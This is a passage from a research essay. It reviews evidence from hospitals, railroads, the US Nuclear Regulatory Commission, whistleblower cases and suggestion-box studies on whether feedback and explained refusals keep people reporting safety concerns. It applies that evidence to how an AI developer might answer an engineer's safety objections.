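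Valley Children's Hospital in California, which has 39 positions for residents, made its changes one after another. This should make it easier to see what feedback added. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* (Vijayan and Limon, 2022) gives the average number of reports per month in each period.

| Period | What the hospital added | Reports per month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
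| Before October 2018 | | 0.6 | |
| October 2018 to March 2019 | Lectures on why and how to report | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| April 2019 to February 2020 | A monthly count of residents' reports for the hospital's board | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| March to October 2020 | Thanks and outcome feedback to each reporter, and news to all residents about reports that led to improvements | 12.3 | 3.5 |
| November 2020 to March 2021 | A request for ideas to prevent each problem, with $10 for the best one | 16.6 | 4.3 |

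The largest increase in Vijayan and Limon's own averages came with the lectures, although they write that the most significant increase came with feedback. The differences between the periods were not statistically significant. Monthly reports rose by three to five each time the hospital introduced a new measure. That pattern would also appear if reporting was becoming normal among the residents, or if they were slowly approaching the hospital's target. The lectures, which the hospital repeated throughout, had asked each resident for at least four reports a year, or 13 a month for the whole programme. Feedback may well have contributed to the later increases, but the sequence can't show how much because the hospital added each new measure to all the earlier ones.

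The programme in Philadelphia is useful because it left out outcome feedback. Herchline, Rojas and colleagues (2022), in *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents*, identified lack of feedback as one of four main barriers, but worked on education, awareness and culture instead. From August 2019 the hospital sent residents tip sheets on how to report. It then held a conference where senior doctors, including the head of the residency programme, talked about their own errors. It also emailed the whole residency programme the names of residents who had reported in the previous month, and a senior leader contacted those residents personally. The last step was an "escape room", in which first-year residents searched a simulated patient's room for safety problems and practised writing a report. Of the 20 residents who took part, four had reported before,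 and 15 reported in the following two months.

The contact from a senior leader was an acknowledgement with thanks, and didn't include what the hospital had found or done. Reports nevertheless rose from 15 to 29 a month, according to the chart Herchline and colleagues used to track them, and the increase lasted for the nine months they followed it. The totals in the same article suggest a smaller rise, from about 16 a month (191 reports in the 12 months before) to about 22 (285 in the 13 months after). Even that is an increase of more than a third, at a hospital that had not begun to tell residents what happened to their reports. Herchline and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effects of their four measures, and that residents may have reported more simply because they knew someone was counting.

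### The SAFE Loop and its trial

Researchers at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles have developed a more ambitious programme, the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop. It changes the whole reporting process, from deciding what to look out for to learning the result. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme worked on a ward for patients with strokes and other neurological conditions.

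The nurses and their managers first chose one problem to focus on, which was nurses taking the wrong medicine, or the wrong patient's medicine, from the ward's automated dispensing machine. The nurses then took a short online course on how to write reports that explain what contributed to an incident, such as the equipment, the surroundings or the way the hospital organises the work. The team asked them to report the chosen problem for three months. It came to shift-change meetings to remind them, and to tell them that it had received and appreciated their reports.

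Meanwhile, investigators read the reports, interviewed nurses for 10 to 15 minutes each and looked up what other hospitals had learned about the problem. The ward's managers used this material to decide what to change. They put a "quiet zone" sign on the machine so that people would not interrupt nurses using it, and held non-urgent phone calls until the morning medicines were done. At the end, every nurse on the ward, including those who had never reported anything, got an email with a two-page plan that explained what contributed to the errors and what the ward was doing about them.

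The number of reports rose in one test and fell in another. In early 2019 the team tried a simpler version on two wards for a few weeks. Reports rose from an average of four a week to ten, and the share that described near misses rose from 6 to 47 per cent. In the fuller test on the neurological ward, nurses filed 48 medication reports in the six months before the test and 41 in the six months during it. Reports about the dispensing machine, which the nurses had chosen to concentrate on, fell from 18 to 8.

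Seferian and colleagues suspect that their own interviews caused the fall in reports, because nurses who could tell a friendly researcher about the machine had less reason to fill in a form. Of the 21 factors they found had contributed to the errors, 17 came up only in interviews and one came up only in a written report. If the interviews did cause the fall, nurses were speaking up more than before even as the number of reports went down. The team also learned that nurses had rarely reported being interrupted at the machine because it happened too often to seem like an incident.

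Neither test gives much evidence about outcome feedback. In the first, the team discussed findings with the nurses every week while also urging them to report, so the effects of the two can't be separated. In the second, the plan went out only after the investigation, so most of the reports counted probably came from nurses who had not yet seen it. The ward also grew from 26 to 59 full-time nurses at some point during the work, which weakens any comparison over time. Seferian and colleagues treat the tests as a check that the programme is feasible and don't claim that it works.

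*Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial of the programme in 20 nursing units at Cedars-Sinai, with about 1,980 nurses. The team sorted the units into five groups of four similar ones, so that intensive care units, for example, would be compared with each other. Within each group, the team randomly assigned two units to get the SAFE Loop and two to carry on as before. The programme ran for six months on each unit that got it, with half starting later than the others. Seferian and colleagues know of no earlier randomised trial of a programme to improve incident reporting in hospitals.

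A rise in reports could mean more errors or more reporting, so the researchers also planned to look for the chosen problems in the records of 1,520 hospital stays. Nurses would search the records for clues, such as a drug used to reverse an overdose of another drug, and doctors would then judge whether an error had occurred. If reports go up while the errors in the records stay level or go down, nurses are probably reporting a larger share of errors. The researchers also planned to collect data after the six months ended, to see whether nurses keep reporting once they have seen the plan and nobody reminds them any more.

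No results seem to be out as of early December 2026. According to a copy of the registration on Syfrah (2022), the trial should have finished in July 2025, but the entry dates from November 2023 and contains no findings. In March 2026 the team published a journal version of *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* by Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2026), which covers the early tests. The published plan lists the rate at which nurses report the chosen problems as a primary outcome, but the registration lists it as secondary, behind the detail in the reports, nurses' views on communication about errors, and the rate of the errors themselves. With this many outcomes, one or two could improve by chance, so it will matter which ones the team treats as the main result.

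Another randomised trial looked at safety culture more broadly. Verbakel, Langelaan and colleagues (2013), in *Cluster randomized, controlled trial on patient safety improvement in general practice*, planned to compare 30 general practices in three groups. One group would fill in a questionnaire about safety culture, and another would also attend a workshop. A difference between those two groups would be evidence about the workshop, but would not show what happens when a practice starts replying to the people who report.

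### Feedback without the rest of the programme

A good result from Cedars-Sinai would also leave it unclear whether feedback made nurses report more. The trial tests all six components of the SAFE Loop together, so Seferian and colleagues expect it will be hard to tell which matter most. Nurses might report more because they chose the problem themselves, because the course taught them how to report, or because someone came to the ward every week and asked. To isolate the effect of feedback, the trial would have needed another set of units that got everything except news of the findings and the plan.

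No one has run such a trial, so a comparison between Iowa and Philadelphia is about the best hospital evidence available. In Iowa, where residents got an email about the outcome of each report, the share of residents who reported within a year rose from 20 to 61 per cent. In Philadelphia, where residents got thanks and recognition but weren't told the outcomes, it rose from roughly 48 to 64 per cent over a similar period. Iowa's increase was much larger, but Iowa started lower and required its first-years to report, and the two hospitals ended at about the same level. Philadelphia's increase shows that a hospital can get considerably more reports without telling staff the outcomes, at least for a year. Feedback may still have helped in Iowa, where residents may have needed it more.

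The comparison is also weak evidence on whether people keep reporting. Feedback may matter less for a first report, which a resident can write out of curiosity or because the programme director asked, than for a fifth. By then, an engaged resident who has heard nothing will have started to doubt that reporting helps. Residents are a poor group for studying this because they leave after a few years and new ones replace them. Frequent reporters, like the South African doctor who had filled in hundreds of forms, would be a better group, but nobody has followed such people through a programme that responds to their reports.

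In Iowa and California, moreover, residents heard how the hospital was addressing their concerns, and in many cases the hospital did address them. The results therefore can't separate the effect of telling residents from the effect of fixing the problems, and they leave open whether telling people adds anything when they can see the fix for themselves.

Little evidence suggests that feedback discourages hospital staff from reporting. Only two of the 57 residents in Iowa said they were less likely to report again, and residents' reports rose in both programmes that told them about outcomes. A hospital that already acts on reports without telling anyone can reasonably expect that telling staff will help, though nobody can say by how much. The effect of bad news is harder to predict. A truthful answer to the doctor whose patients fell from broken beds would have been that the hospital had no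 money for new ones, and none of these programmes tested how an answer like that affects later reporting.

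## What do reporting systems outside hospitals show?

In the United States, pilots and railroad workers can report safety problems through systems that also protect them from discipline. Some of these systems have run for many years, but the protection makes it harder to tell how feedback affects reporting. A worker who reports to avoid punishment may report again without hearing anything back.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. NASA, the US space agency, runs it, so pilots don't have to confess a mistake to their own airline. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) describes how NASA, which had received more than 1.1 million reports by 2013, analyses them, adds them to a public collection, and warns the industry about hazards through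 a newsletter, a journal and research studies. A pilot may recognise her own report in the newsletter, but because it covers hazards across the whole industry, it won't usually tell her what her airline did.

### How a railroad report gets an answer

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) adapts this model to railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates them, began testing it in 2007 and pays for it. Suppose a train crew goes through a switch set the wrong way and damages it, and the conductor sends a report to NASA. According to the reporting form on NASA's website, an identification strip stamped with the date serves as proof that the conductor reported, which makes it an acknowledgement.

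A NASA analyst may phone the conductor for more detail. NASA then removes anything that could identify the conductor and passes the report to the railroad's peer review team of union representatives, managers and a federal inspector. The team looks for causes and recommends a fix, such as painting the switch so crews can see which way it is set. If the team can't arrange the fix itself, more senior managers decide whether to make it. The railroad should then tell its workforce what it changed.

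This design does not include a personal answer about the outcome, because the review team usually doesn't know who wrote the report. The conductor has to learn about the fix from a newsletter or a notice, or by seeing the painted switch.

Any news that reporters receive also comes late. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that NASA took between 30 and 90 days to process a report, which then had to wait for the review team's next meeting. Thirty of those days were a deliberate delay to make it harder to guess who had reported. Only 50 to 60 per cent of the reporters NASA tried to reach by phone responded, perhaps because the calls came from an unknown number.

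Multer and colleagues suggest that the Federal Railroad Administration look at ASAP, a programme of the US aviation regulator, as a model for changing C3RS. Under ASAP, confidential reports go straight to the employer, and reporters get similar protection from discipline. The employer gets the report sooner and can question the reporter. It could also reply in person, but only if employees trust it with their names. A National Academies review of incident reporting at airports lists feedback to reporters who are not anonymous among the features of a good system, but gives no measure of how much it helps.

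### Willingness and reports at four railroads

Ranney and colleagues followed the first four railroads to test C3RS, two freight and two passenger, for about five years each. They counted reports, interviewed workers and managers, and compared accidents before and after the program began. At three of the railroads, they also surveyed workers near the start and at the end. They identified the railroads only by number.

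| Railroad | Monthly reports per 100 workers, early and later | Workers willing to report, start and end | Derailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1.37, then 0.87 | About 50%, then 83% | Down 41%, with no significant change at a comparison site |
| Site 2 | 0.75, then 0.45 | About 50%, then 83% | One type down 30% while crews used C3RS heavily |
| Site 3 | 0.57, then 0.80 | No figures | Down 20%, which could be due to chance |
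| Site 4 | 3.10 throughout | 82%, then 62% | Down, but no more than in areas without C3RS |

Three railroads had figures for both workers' willingness to report and the number of reports, and the two did not move in the same direction at any of them. At Sites 1 and 2, many more workers said they would report, but the railroads received fewer reports. Several things may explain the drop. Site 1 launched another large safety programme at about the time reports fell. At Site 2, staff changed at the outside organisation that received the reports, which may have made workers hesitate, and reporting may have recovered later. If the fixes prevented derailments, workers also had less to report. But some of the 83 per cent may have said yes in the survey simply because it was easy to do so.

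Site 4 received about three times as many reports per worker as Site 1, the next highest, but by most other measures it was the least successful of the four. Many of its reports had too little detail for the review team to find the cause of a problem, and the railroad made few fixes and left the programme when the test ended. A high number of reports can even be a bad sign. The National Academies review cites the researcher Macrae's point that repeated reports of the same type of event suggest that people are good at reporting but the organisation is poor at learning.

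The railroads that tried C3RS were also unusual. Only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads were taking part in August 2022, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

### Protection from discipline

C3RS protects workers in two ways. If the railroad doesn't know about an event, NASA conceals who reported it. If the railroad does know, its agreement with its unions and the regulator bars it from disciplining workers for specified kinds of events if they report them.

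At three of the railroads, 44 per cent of the reports (720) described events that the worker had also told the railroad about directly. These workers had an obvious reason to report, since doing so could save them from a suspension. The other 56 per cent (910) described events that the railroad would not otherwise have known about. These are better evidence that people were willing to speak up, because most of these workers could probably have avoided punishment by saying nothing, though some may have wanted protection in case the event came to light later.

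Site 2 shows that protection from discipline can increase reporting on its own. Crews that had damaged a switch used to try to repair it themselves to avoid discipline, and a bad repair could derail the next train. Once C3RS protected them, they told their supervisors, who sent trained mechanics. Derailments of this kind fell by 30 per cent in the periods when crews were reporting damaged switches, even after Ranney and colleagues allowed for snowfall, and returned to roughly their old level when the reports stopped. Feedback is unlikely to have played much part, because the crews already wanted the switches repaired and needed only a safe way to ask.

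This works only as long as workers believe in the protection. At Site 4, managers disciplined some people who had reported, and one lost six months of work over an offence related to his report. Multer and colleagues found a similar problem at other railroads, where it was not always clear which events the agreement covered. Some workers reported events they thought were covered, then faced discipline when the review team decided they weren't. Afterwards, the railroads received fewer reports, or vaguer ones from people afraid that the details would identify them. In these cases, learning what had happened to a report discouraged workers from reporting.

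At the end of the test, Ranney and colleagues asked the workers at Site 4 who were unwilling to report why. Fifty-five per cent said reporting was too much bother, 29 per cent worried about punishment, and 23 per cent did not think it would change anything. Better feedback could mainly help the last group. Bother was also a major obstacle for English hospital staff, who complained about how long reporting takes.

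Over the same five years, however, workers at Site 4 became slightly more comfortable raising concerns with their supervisors, from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. An employee who stops using a formal channel may still talk to a manager, so a company that counts only formal reports could wrongly conclude that the employee has stopped speaking up.

### News about what changed

The most direct evidence about feedback comes from Ranney and colleagues' interviews. Workers said they weren't sure reporting mattered if they didn't hear about fixes that followed from their reports. They also said that hearing what the programme had achieved motivated them to give more detail. This fits the belief model, although the workers were describing their own motives and the news that encouraged them was good.

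At all four railroads, the two weakest parts of the programme were telling the workforce about fixes and checking whether the fixes worked. The railroads used newsletters, signs and training sessions, but some of the people Ranney and colleagues interviewed could not name one fix. A lack of time and concerns about confidentiality were partly to blame. Five years later, Multer and colleagues found that most railroads still kept only informal records of their fixes, so they had little to tell employees.

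Willingness to report rose from about half to 83 per cent at Sites 1 and 2, although their communication was mostly mediocre. It fell at Site 4, which also communicated poorly, so communication probably doesn't explain much of the difference. The larger differences were that Sites 1 and 2 made more fixes, with the unions' help, and settled disputes about discipline in ways that kept workers' trust. This is weak evidence because it compares only three railroads, but it suggests that fixing problems and protecting workers mattered more than communicating with them.

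Workers could also see many of the fixes without reading about them. Site 1 put reflective markers on its switches and added a camera to a part of the yard where trains had derailed. Site 2 fitted a clip in the driver's cab to keep paperwork about speed limits in view. A driver who had reported that the paperwork was hard to see would have found the clip on her next shift. A letter would have added little beyond confirming that her report was the reason for it.

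In other cases, the message was the fix. Multer and colleagues sorted 232 fixes from railroads in the programme by type. The largest group was 46 written communications, such as notices reminding crews of a hazard. Only 36 fixes changed the equipment or the physical surroundings. A worker who reports a confusing speed limit and then reads a notice explaining it gets the answer and the fix together, so no study could separate their effects. She might also find the notice disappointing if she had asked for a new sign.

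At most of the four railroads in the first evaluation, even members of the review teams complained that senior managers did not tell them which recommendations they had approved, why they had rejected others, or how far the work had progressed. The managers complained that the recommendations left out how often a problem occurred and what a fix would cost. The union representatives on these teams were well placed to explain decisions to their colleagues, but they needed to hear the explanations first.

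Metro-North, a commuter railroad in the New York area, later made an unusually thorough attempt to improve communication. It hired a programme manager, who told Multer and colleagues that "for so long, people really never saw anything coming out of C3RS". The railroad built an online dashboard that shows what workers have reported, where, and in which kinds of job, and opened it to everyone with a company email address. The manager and senior colleagues began visiting workplaces to answer questions and correct myths about the programme. When the railroad already knew about an event, the review team invited the workers involved to a confidential interview conducted by union representatives.

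In the most recent 12 months, Metro-North received more reports than before the pandemic. The share of workers who responded to NASA's calls also rose to 62 per cent, and incidents fell at the three locations where they had been most common. These results are encouraging, but the dashboard arrived with a new manager, new training and a lot of personal attention, so it may not explain them alone. NASA and the review teams also told Multer and colleagues that reports tend to increase whenever a railroad reintroduces the programme to its workers. Similarly, residents at the hospital in Philadelphia reported more after training and thanks, without hearing the outcomes. The dashboard mostly shows that other people are reporting, and gives less information about what the railroad did in response.

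Workers may also judge a programme by what happened to earlier ones. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a trial at three terminals of one of the largest US freight railroads. Workers there doubted that the programme would keep their names confidential and protect them from discipline, and many reports lacked detail. One possible reason is that the trial was due to last a year, and the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. The evaluators concluded that people come to trust such a programme when they see that colleagues who report are not disciplined and that improvements follow.

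That conclusion is plausible, but the evaluators based it on what review teams, safety managers and federal inspectors said the workers thought. They also collected their information in the first nine months, before trust had much time to grow. The trial does show that news of a fix can fail to spread. One team replaced some outdated terminology at its own terminal but had not suggested changing it at others. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem.

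### Experts who dispute a decision

Most railroad reports describe something a team can investigate, such as a damaged switch or a speeding train. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the safety of nuclear power plants, also has to answer its own experts when they think it has made the wrong technical judgement. Their concerns are closer to those of the engineer who accepts all the facts about a test but thinks six days of trials were too few.

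The NRC offers its employees three ways to object, according to a blog post about its own assessment of the process (NRC, 2014). It encourages employees to settle disagreements informally first. If that fails and the decision is still under review, an employee can use the non-concurrence process. Once the agency has taken a position, the employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) on a technical, legal or policy issue. According to an NRC poster, contractors may also file DPOs, and non-concurrence exists to make sure a differing view is "heard, understood, and considered".

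*Chillin' at the NRC*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, describes how staff could object to an inspection report on the Oconee nuclear plant. Staff who reviewed the draft could sign it or refuse. Those who refused could explain why on a form, and the agency then had to give a formal written response. If that response did not satisfy them, they could file a differing professional opinion (DPO). An inspector who had not taken part in the inspection could not use the form, but could file a DPO if she disagreed with the report. A reviewer can therefore get two formal answers to one disagreement, but must decide after the first whether a second attempt is worth the trouble.

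A DPO goes to people who were not responsible for the original decision. In one version of its rules, the NRC (2004) promised an independent and impartial review by people who know the subject. It also promised that management would hear and consider the employee's view, and that employees would be "kept fully informed of the status of milestones throughout the process". These are status updates in the sense used here. The rules forbade retaliation and said the agency should recognise people whose DPOs had contributed significantly to its work. An earlier NRC review mentions guidelines for appeals and ad hoc panels that handled the cases.

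On paper, this is a much fuller response than railroad workers get. In 2014 the agency assessed the process and found that it was sound, that staff knew about it, and that most would be willing to use it. But most people who say they would use such a process have probably never tried it. To learn whether the answers keep people speaking up, the agency would need to ask people who have filed a DPO whether they would file another, and to look separately at those whose DPOs were rejected.

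Other surveys of people who had raised formal objections are much less favourable. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes one in which only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews after they objected, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, 25 per cent thought objecting had lost them a promotion, and 25 per cent said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. These figures may mostly describe non-concurrence, the earlier step, because the question about views considered before a decision fits it better than DPOs.

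Some of these people may already have been in conflict with their managers, and a poor review is not always a punishment. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews. The agency's enforcement office also pointed out that believing dissent has bad consequences can deter people even where there have been none.

Figures from a later survey of DPO users, in 2016, look even worse. According to Utility Dive, everyone who answered felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reproduces the chart behind these figures and calls it prima facie evidence of a chilling effect at the agency, because "at least one worker" felt filing a DPO had negative consequences. But if only a handful of people answered, the 100 per cent figure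 may mean very little, and it can't show that things had become worse since the previous survey in 2013.

These surveys do not compare employees who got a good explanation with employees who got a poor one, so they cannot show what the explanations achieved. They do suggest that an employee can get a formal answer and still feel punished. An expert may read a careful reply from an independent panel and then find that her manager no longer invites her to meetings. She might believe that the agency takes arguments seriously and still decide not to make another one because of how her manager treated her. This fits Sherf and colleagues' finding that employees' belief that speaking up has an effect is largely separate from their belief that it is safe.

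The agency has also had trouble delivering the answers it promised. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) describes a project the agency began in 2018 to improve both processes. In October 2025, more than 20 years after the rules promised to keep employees fully informed, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, still recommended that the agency improve internal communication during the DPO process. It also recommended deciding DPOs faster and suggested ways to resolve disagreements without escalating them.

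### Taking a concern outside

Some people keep reporting a problem even though they have little faith in the response. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, including energy, intelligence and finance. For each case, Beri and Baker used interviews, news articles and other sources to work out what encouraged the person to report and what held them back.

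In 12 of the 30 cases, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report. In five cases this was not an obstacle, and in the other 13 the sources were unclear. The true share in the sample is therefore between 40 per cent, if none of the unclear cases involved such doubts, and 83 per cent, if all of them did. The range for fear of retaliation is almost the same, at 43 to 83 per cent, so it is impossible to tell from these cases which was more common.

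All 30 people reported despite their doubts, so we can't tell from this sample how many others kept quiet because they expected no response. Famous cases are also over-represented, and the wrongdoing in them was often serious. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seem to have had moral reasons for speaking up. Even a small chance of success seems to have been enough, as the belief model predicts for problems that matter so much to the reporter.

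Many of them did change whom they told. Half made their first report to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to someone outside. Beri and Baker note that Vandekerckhove and Phillips found a similar movement towards more independent recipients in an earlier study of whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may have gone outside because their reports went unanswered, because the organisation refused to act, or because it punished them, as happened in 57 to 67 per cent of the 30 cases. A better answer might have helped those whose reports went unanswered, but it probably wouldn't have satisfied people whose employer was continuing the wrongdoing. The wrongdoing was still going on in 80 per cent of the cases.

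These cases make repeat reporting harder to define. An employee who reports a problem to her manager, hears nothing, and then goes to a regulator or a newspaper has reported again, and has perhaps become more determined. In her company's records, she would appear to have reported once and stopped.

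## Does an explained refusal keep people reporting?

Most of the hospitals and railroads that told staff about outcomes had at least some good news to share. An AI developer will often have to tell an employee that it won't do what she asked, because management thinks the release is safe enough without it. Researchers have tested refusals mainly on people who suggest improvements. These people tend to be more willing to speak up after a considerate refusal with reasons than after silence. The evidence that they then speak up more comes mostly from websites, where the people making suggestions don't have a boss.

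### Refusals from a manager

*Voice resilience* (King, Ryan and Van Dyne, 2019) examines what keeps employees making suggestions after a manager has turned one down. It distinguishes specific explanations, which give detailed reasons, from sensitive ones, which are polite and show concern for the person. In a field study and a laboratory experiment, an explanation's sensitivity predicted how safe people felt speaking up and how much they spoke up afterwards, but its specificity did not.

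An earlier experiment suggests that these effects may be small. King (2015), in a master's thesis also called *Voice Resilience*, asked students to imagine working for a marketing firm and to suggest improvements to their supervisor's campaign plan and flyer. Three to five days later, the 324 students in the final sample learned that the firm would not use their suggestions. King randomly varied whether the supervisor's letter was detailed or vague, considerate or blunt, and whether it blamed the quality of the suggestions or a lack of resources. Some students got no reply from the supervisor, and others got the promise of a bonus instead of an explanation. Everyone then saw material for a new client and had another chance to make suggestions.

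| What the student got | Students | Speaking up is worthwhile (1–5) | Speaking up is safe (1–5) | Willing to speak up (1–5) | New suggestions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, considerate letter | 66 | 3.66 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 1.97 |
| Vague, blunt letter | 62 | 3.54 | 3.71 | 3.74 | 1.97 |
| No reply | 32 | 3.39 | 3.63 | 3.55 | 2.16 |
| Bonus | 32 | 3.63 | 3.59 | 3.81 | 2.38 |

Compared with no reply, the detailed and considerate letter made students see speaking up as more worthwhile and made them more willing to do it, both by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The vague, blunt letter did not clearly make speaking up seem more worthwhile or safer than no reply did. Students who got the detailed letter did not make more suggestions than those who got no reply, but the number of suggestions is a crude measure because it also depends on how many flaws a student sees in a flyer,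 and the group without a reply was small. Still, students' stated willingness to speak up had a correlation of only 0.13 with the number of suggestions they made, so a company that asks staff whether they would report again may learn little about whether they will.

A considerate tone alone had even less effect, raising felt safety from 3.68 to 3.76, about an eighth of a standard deviation. This was statistically significant only when King controlled for traits such as self-esteem. Willingness to speak up was almost the same after considerate and blunt letters (3.74 and 3.73). King did find a statistical path from sensitivity through felt safety to willingness, but that analysis used students' own ratings of the letter's sensitivity. Students in a good mood might rate all three highly, and so might staff in the hospital surveys.

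Detailed reasons made no significant difference in this experiment, but the test was weak because students found even the detailed letters rather generic, rating them 2.37 out of five for specificity, against 1.87 for the vague ones. In two experiments reported in *Disagreeing with Employees’ Constructive Disagreement*, Qian, Hamstra and colleagues (2025) found that specific reasons for a refusal made people feel safer, which indirectly encouraged them to speak up again. An earlier review of 163 articles, *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), had concluded that refusals led people to speak up again only when managers explained them sensitively. However, it cites only King and colleagues for this, and it was finished before Qian and colleagues' article came out. It now seems more likely that sensitivity and specificity both help, and that reasons have to be noticeably specific to make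 a difference.

Both teams found that a good refusal works by making people feel safer, which is surprising if the main purpose of feedback is to keep them from thinking that speaking up is futile. A manager who says no carefully may be showing that the suggestion hasn't harmed the relationship. In the model of the engineer's decision, she would then expect less harm from reporting, but she wouldn't think it more likely to succeed. But in King's experiment the refusal came from the supervisor, whose resentment an employee would have most reason to fear. A letter from a compliance team can't reassure the engineer about the head of the test in the same way.

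A refusal letter is also only one event in a longer relationship. Maryland Smith Research (2021), from the University of Maryland's business school, describes interviews in which new employees' willingness to speak up either grew from month to month or fell steeply, depending on their manager. How an engineer reads a refusal will probably depend on whether their manager has encouraged or discouraged them over the past year.

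### Silence compared with a refusal

There is far more data on people who send ideas to companies they don't work for. Piezunka and Dahlander (2019), in *Idea Rejected, Tie Formed*, analysed ideas that 1,336,154 people had submitted to 70,159 organisations through crowdsourcing, where a company asks the public for suggestions. Among newcomers whose first idea was not chosen, those who got an explicit rejection were more likely to submit another than those who heard nothing. Their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, *In Crowdsourcing, You Have to Know How to Say “No Thanks”*, adds that 88 per cent of people got no response to their first idea, and that even a bare rejection was better than no response.

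Rejections with an explanation did more to keep people submitting ideas, especially when they matched the style of the original idea, for example by answering a formal message formally. Engaging more with the substance of the idea made no difference, nor did using the person's name. These results are hard to explain if people only want to know their chances of success, because a bare rejection is bad news about those chances. They are consistent with people valuing being heard for its own sake. But a rejection also shows that somebody reads the submissions, so newcomers could reasonably take it as a sign that a better idea might succeed.

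The organisations also chose whom to answer. They may have replied to people whose ideas showed promise, and organisations that reply may be more pleasant to deal with in other ways. Piezunka and Dahlander used differences in how organisations wrote their rejections to work out why the rejections had an effect, but the rejections were not randomly assigned.

*Not Good Enough, but Try Again!* (Aaltonen and Wattal, 2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. It studies Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions and which rejects questions that don't meet its standards. The site changed its rejection notices to explain the reasons better, and the paper compares newcomers whose first question was rejected before the change with those whose first question was rejected after it. The clearer notices raised the share who stayed by about 21.7 percentage points. If 30 in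 100 would have stayed after the old notice, for example, about 52 would after the new one.

This is the strongest evidence that the wording of a refusal can change what people do, since everyone in the comparison was refused and the newcomers had no control over which notice they saw. Which part of the wording mattered is less clear. In Temple University's *If at first you don't succeed, try, try again?* (2025), Wattal says that being friendlier or more informative can make a difference. People who ask programming questions also want an answer for themselves, so they have a strong reason to try again once they know what was wrong.

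Lehmann, Beretta and colleagues (2025), in *Are you judging me or my idea?*, analysed 1,143 ideas that factory workers at a car company submitted to their employer over five years, and also ran an online experiment. When the company rejected an idea, giving constructive reasons about the idea made the person's next idea more likely to succeed, especially if the reasons were easy to read. The speed of the reply made no significant difference. Comments about the person were less useful, and Lehmann and colleagues advise against phrases such as "Please keep submitting ideas".

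In Canadian HR Reporter's *Psychological safety depends on managerial sensitivity, says expert*, King seems to recommend almost the opposite, advising leaders to use language that encourages workers to offer more ideas. The two pieces of advice serve different aims, since King and colleagues studied whether people keep speaking up and Lehmann and colleagues studied whether the next idea is any good. An encouraging sentence probably does little harm in a letter that also gives reasons, but encouragement is a poor substitute for the reasons.

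Dirk Deichmann of Rotterdam School of Management found that a refusal doesn't necessarily discourage employees. According to HRreview's *Rejection is good for 'em, finds employee survey*, he studied 1,800 suggestions sent to one company's online suggestion box over 12 years. People whose first idea was rejected were more likely to submit another than people whose first idea was accepted, perhaps because those who succeeded had already used their one good idea. Those who came back were mostly rejected again, and on average they gave up after 27 rejections. At most 66 people could have sent 27 of the 1,800 suggestions each, so this average describes a small group of frequent contributors.

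People can persist like this when making a suggestion is almost no burden. In the belief model, someone who starts with an open mind and values success at 100 would last for 27 refusals if the burden of each attempt were about 6.5. The engineer, whose burden was 40, stopped much earlier. Deichmann told HR magazine that people in the most innovative companies don't expect an unsuccessful idea to come up again in a meeting with their manager.

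### What makes an explanation adequate

Research on explanations in general is older and broader. *To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they responded with cooperation, retaliation or withdrawal. The studies covered events such as dismissals and poor performance reviews, but according to King, none covered explanations for turning down an employee's suggestion. King notes that explanations soften reactions to bad news only when people find them adequate, and names specificity and sensitivity as the two criteria for adequacy.

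Shaw and colleagues also compared excuses, in which a manager denies responsibility or points to circumstances such as a budget cut, with justifications, in which the manager accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reports that excuses generally worked better, provided people found the circumstances believable. The analysis draws on the theory that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened, so a believable excuse works by convincing them that there was no alternative. *Explanations*, a study of customers whom a business had let down, found that excuses and apologies satisfied people more than justifications did, but only when the explanation seemed high in quality.

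This advice is a poor fit for an AI developer. If the company tells the engineer that there was no time for four more days of trials before the launch, that excuse will probably leave her more worried than before. She needs a justification, namely that four more days would not have changed what anyone knew about the model. King's experiment also found no clear advantage for excuses. Students who heard that the firm lacked resources felt no safer than those who heard that their ideas weren't good enough. They were slightly less willing to speak up again (3.65 against 3.81), but made slightly more suggestions.

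None of these studies shows that a poor explanation is worse than silence, and in King's experiment the two did about equally well. A false explanation could still do harm that a one-off experiment can't detect. The engineer can check her explanation against the logs, whereas the students had no way to find out whether the marketing firm was really short of money. If she sees that the scores were still rising on day six, she will trust the next letter less.

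### People with ideas and people with warnings

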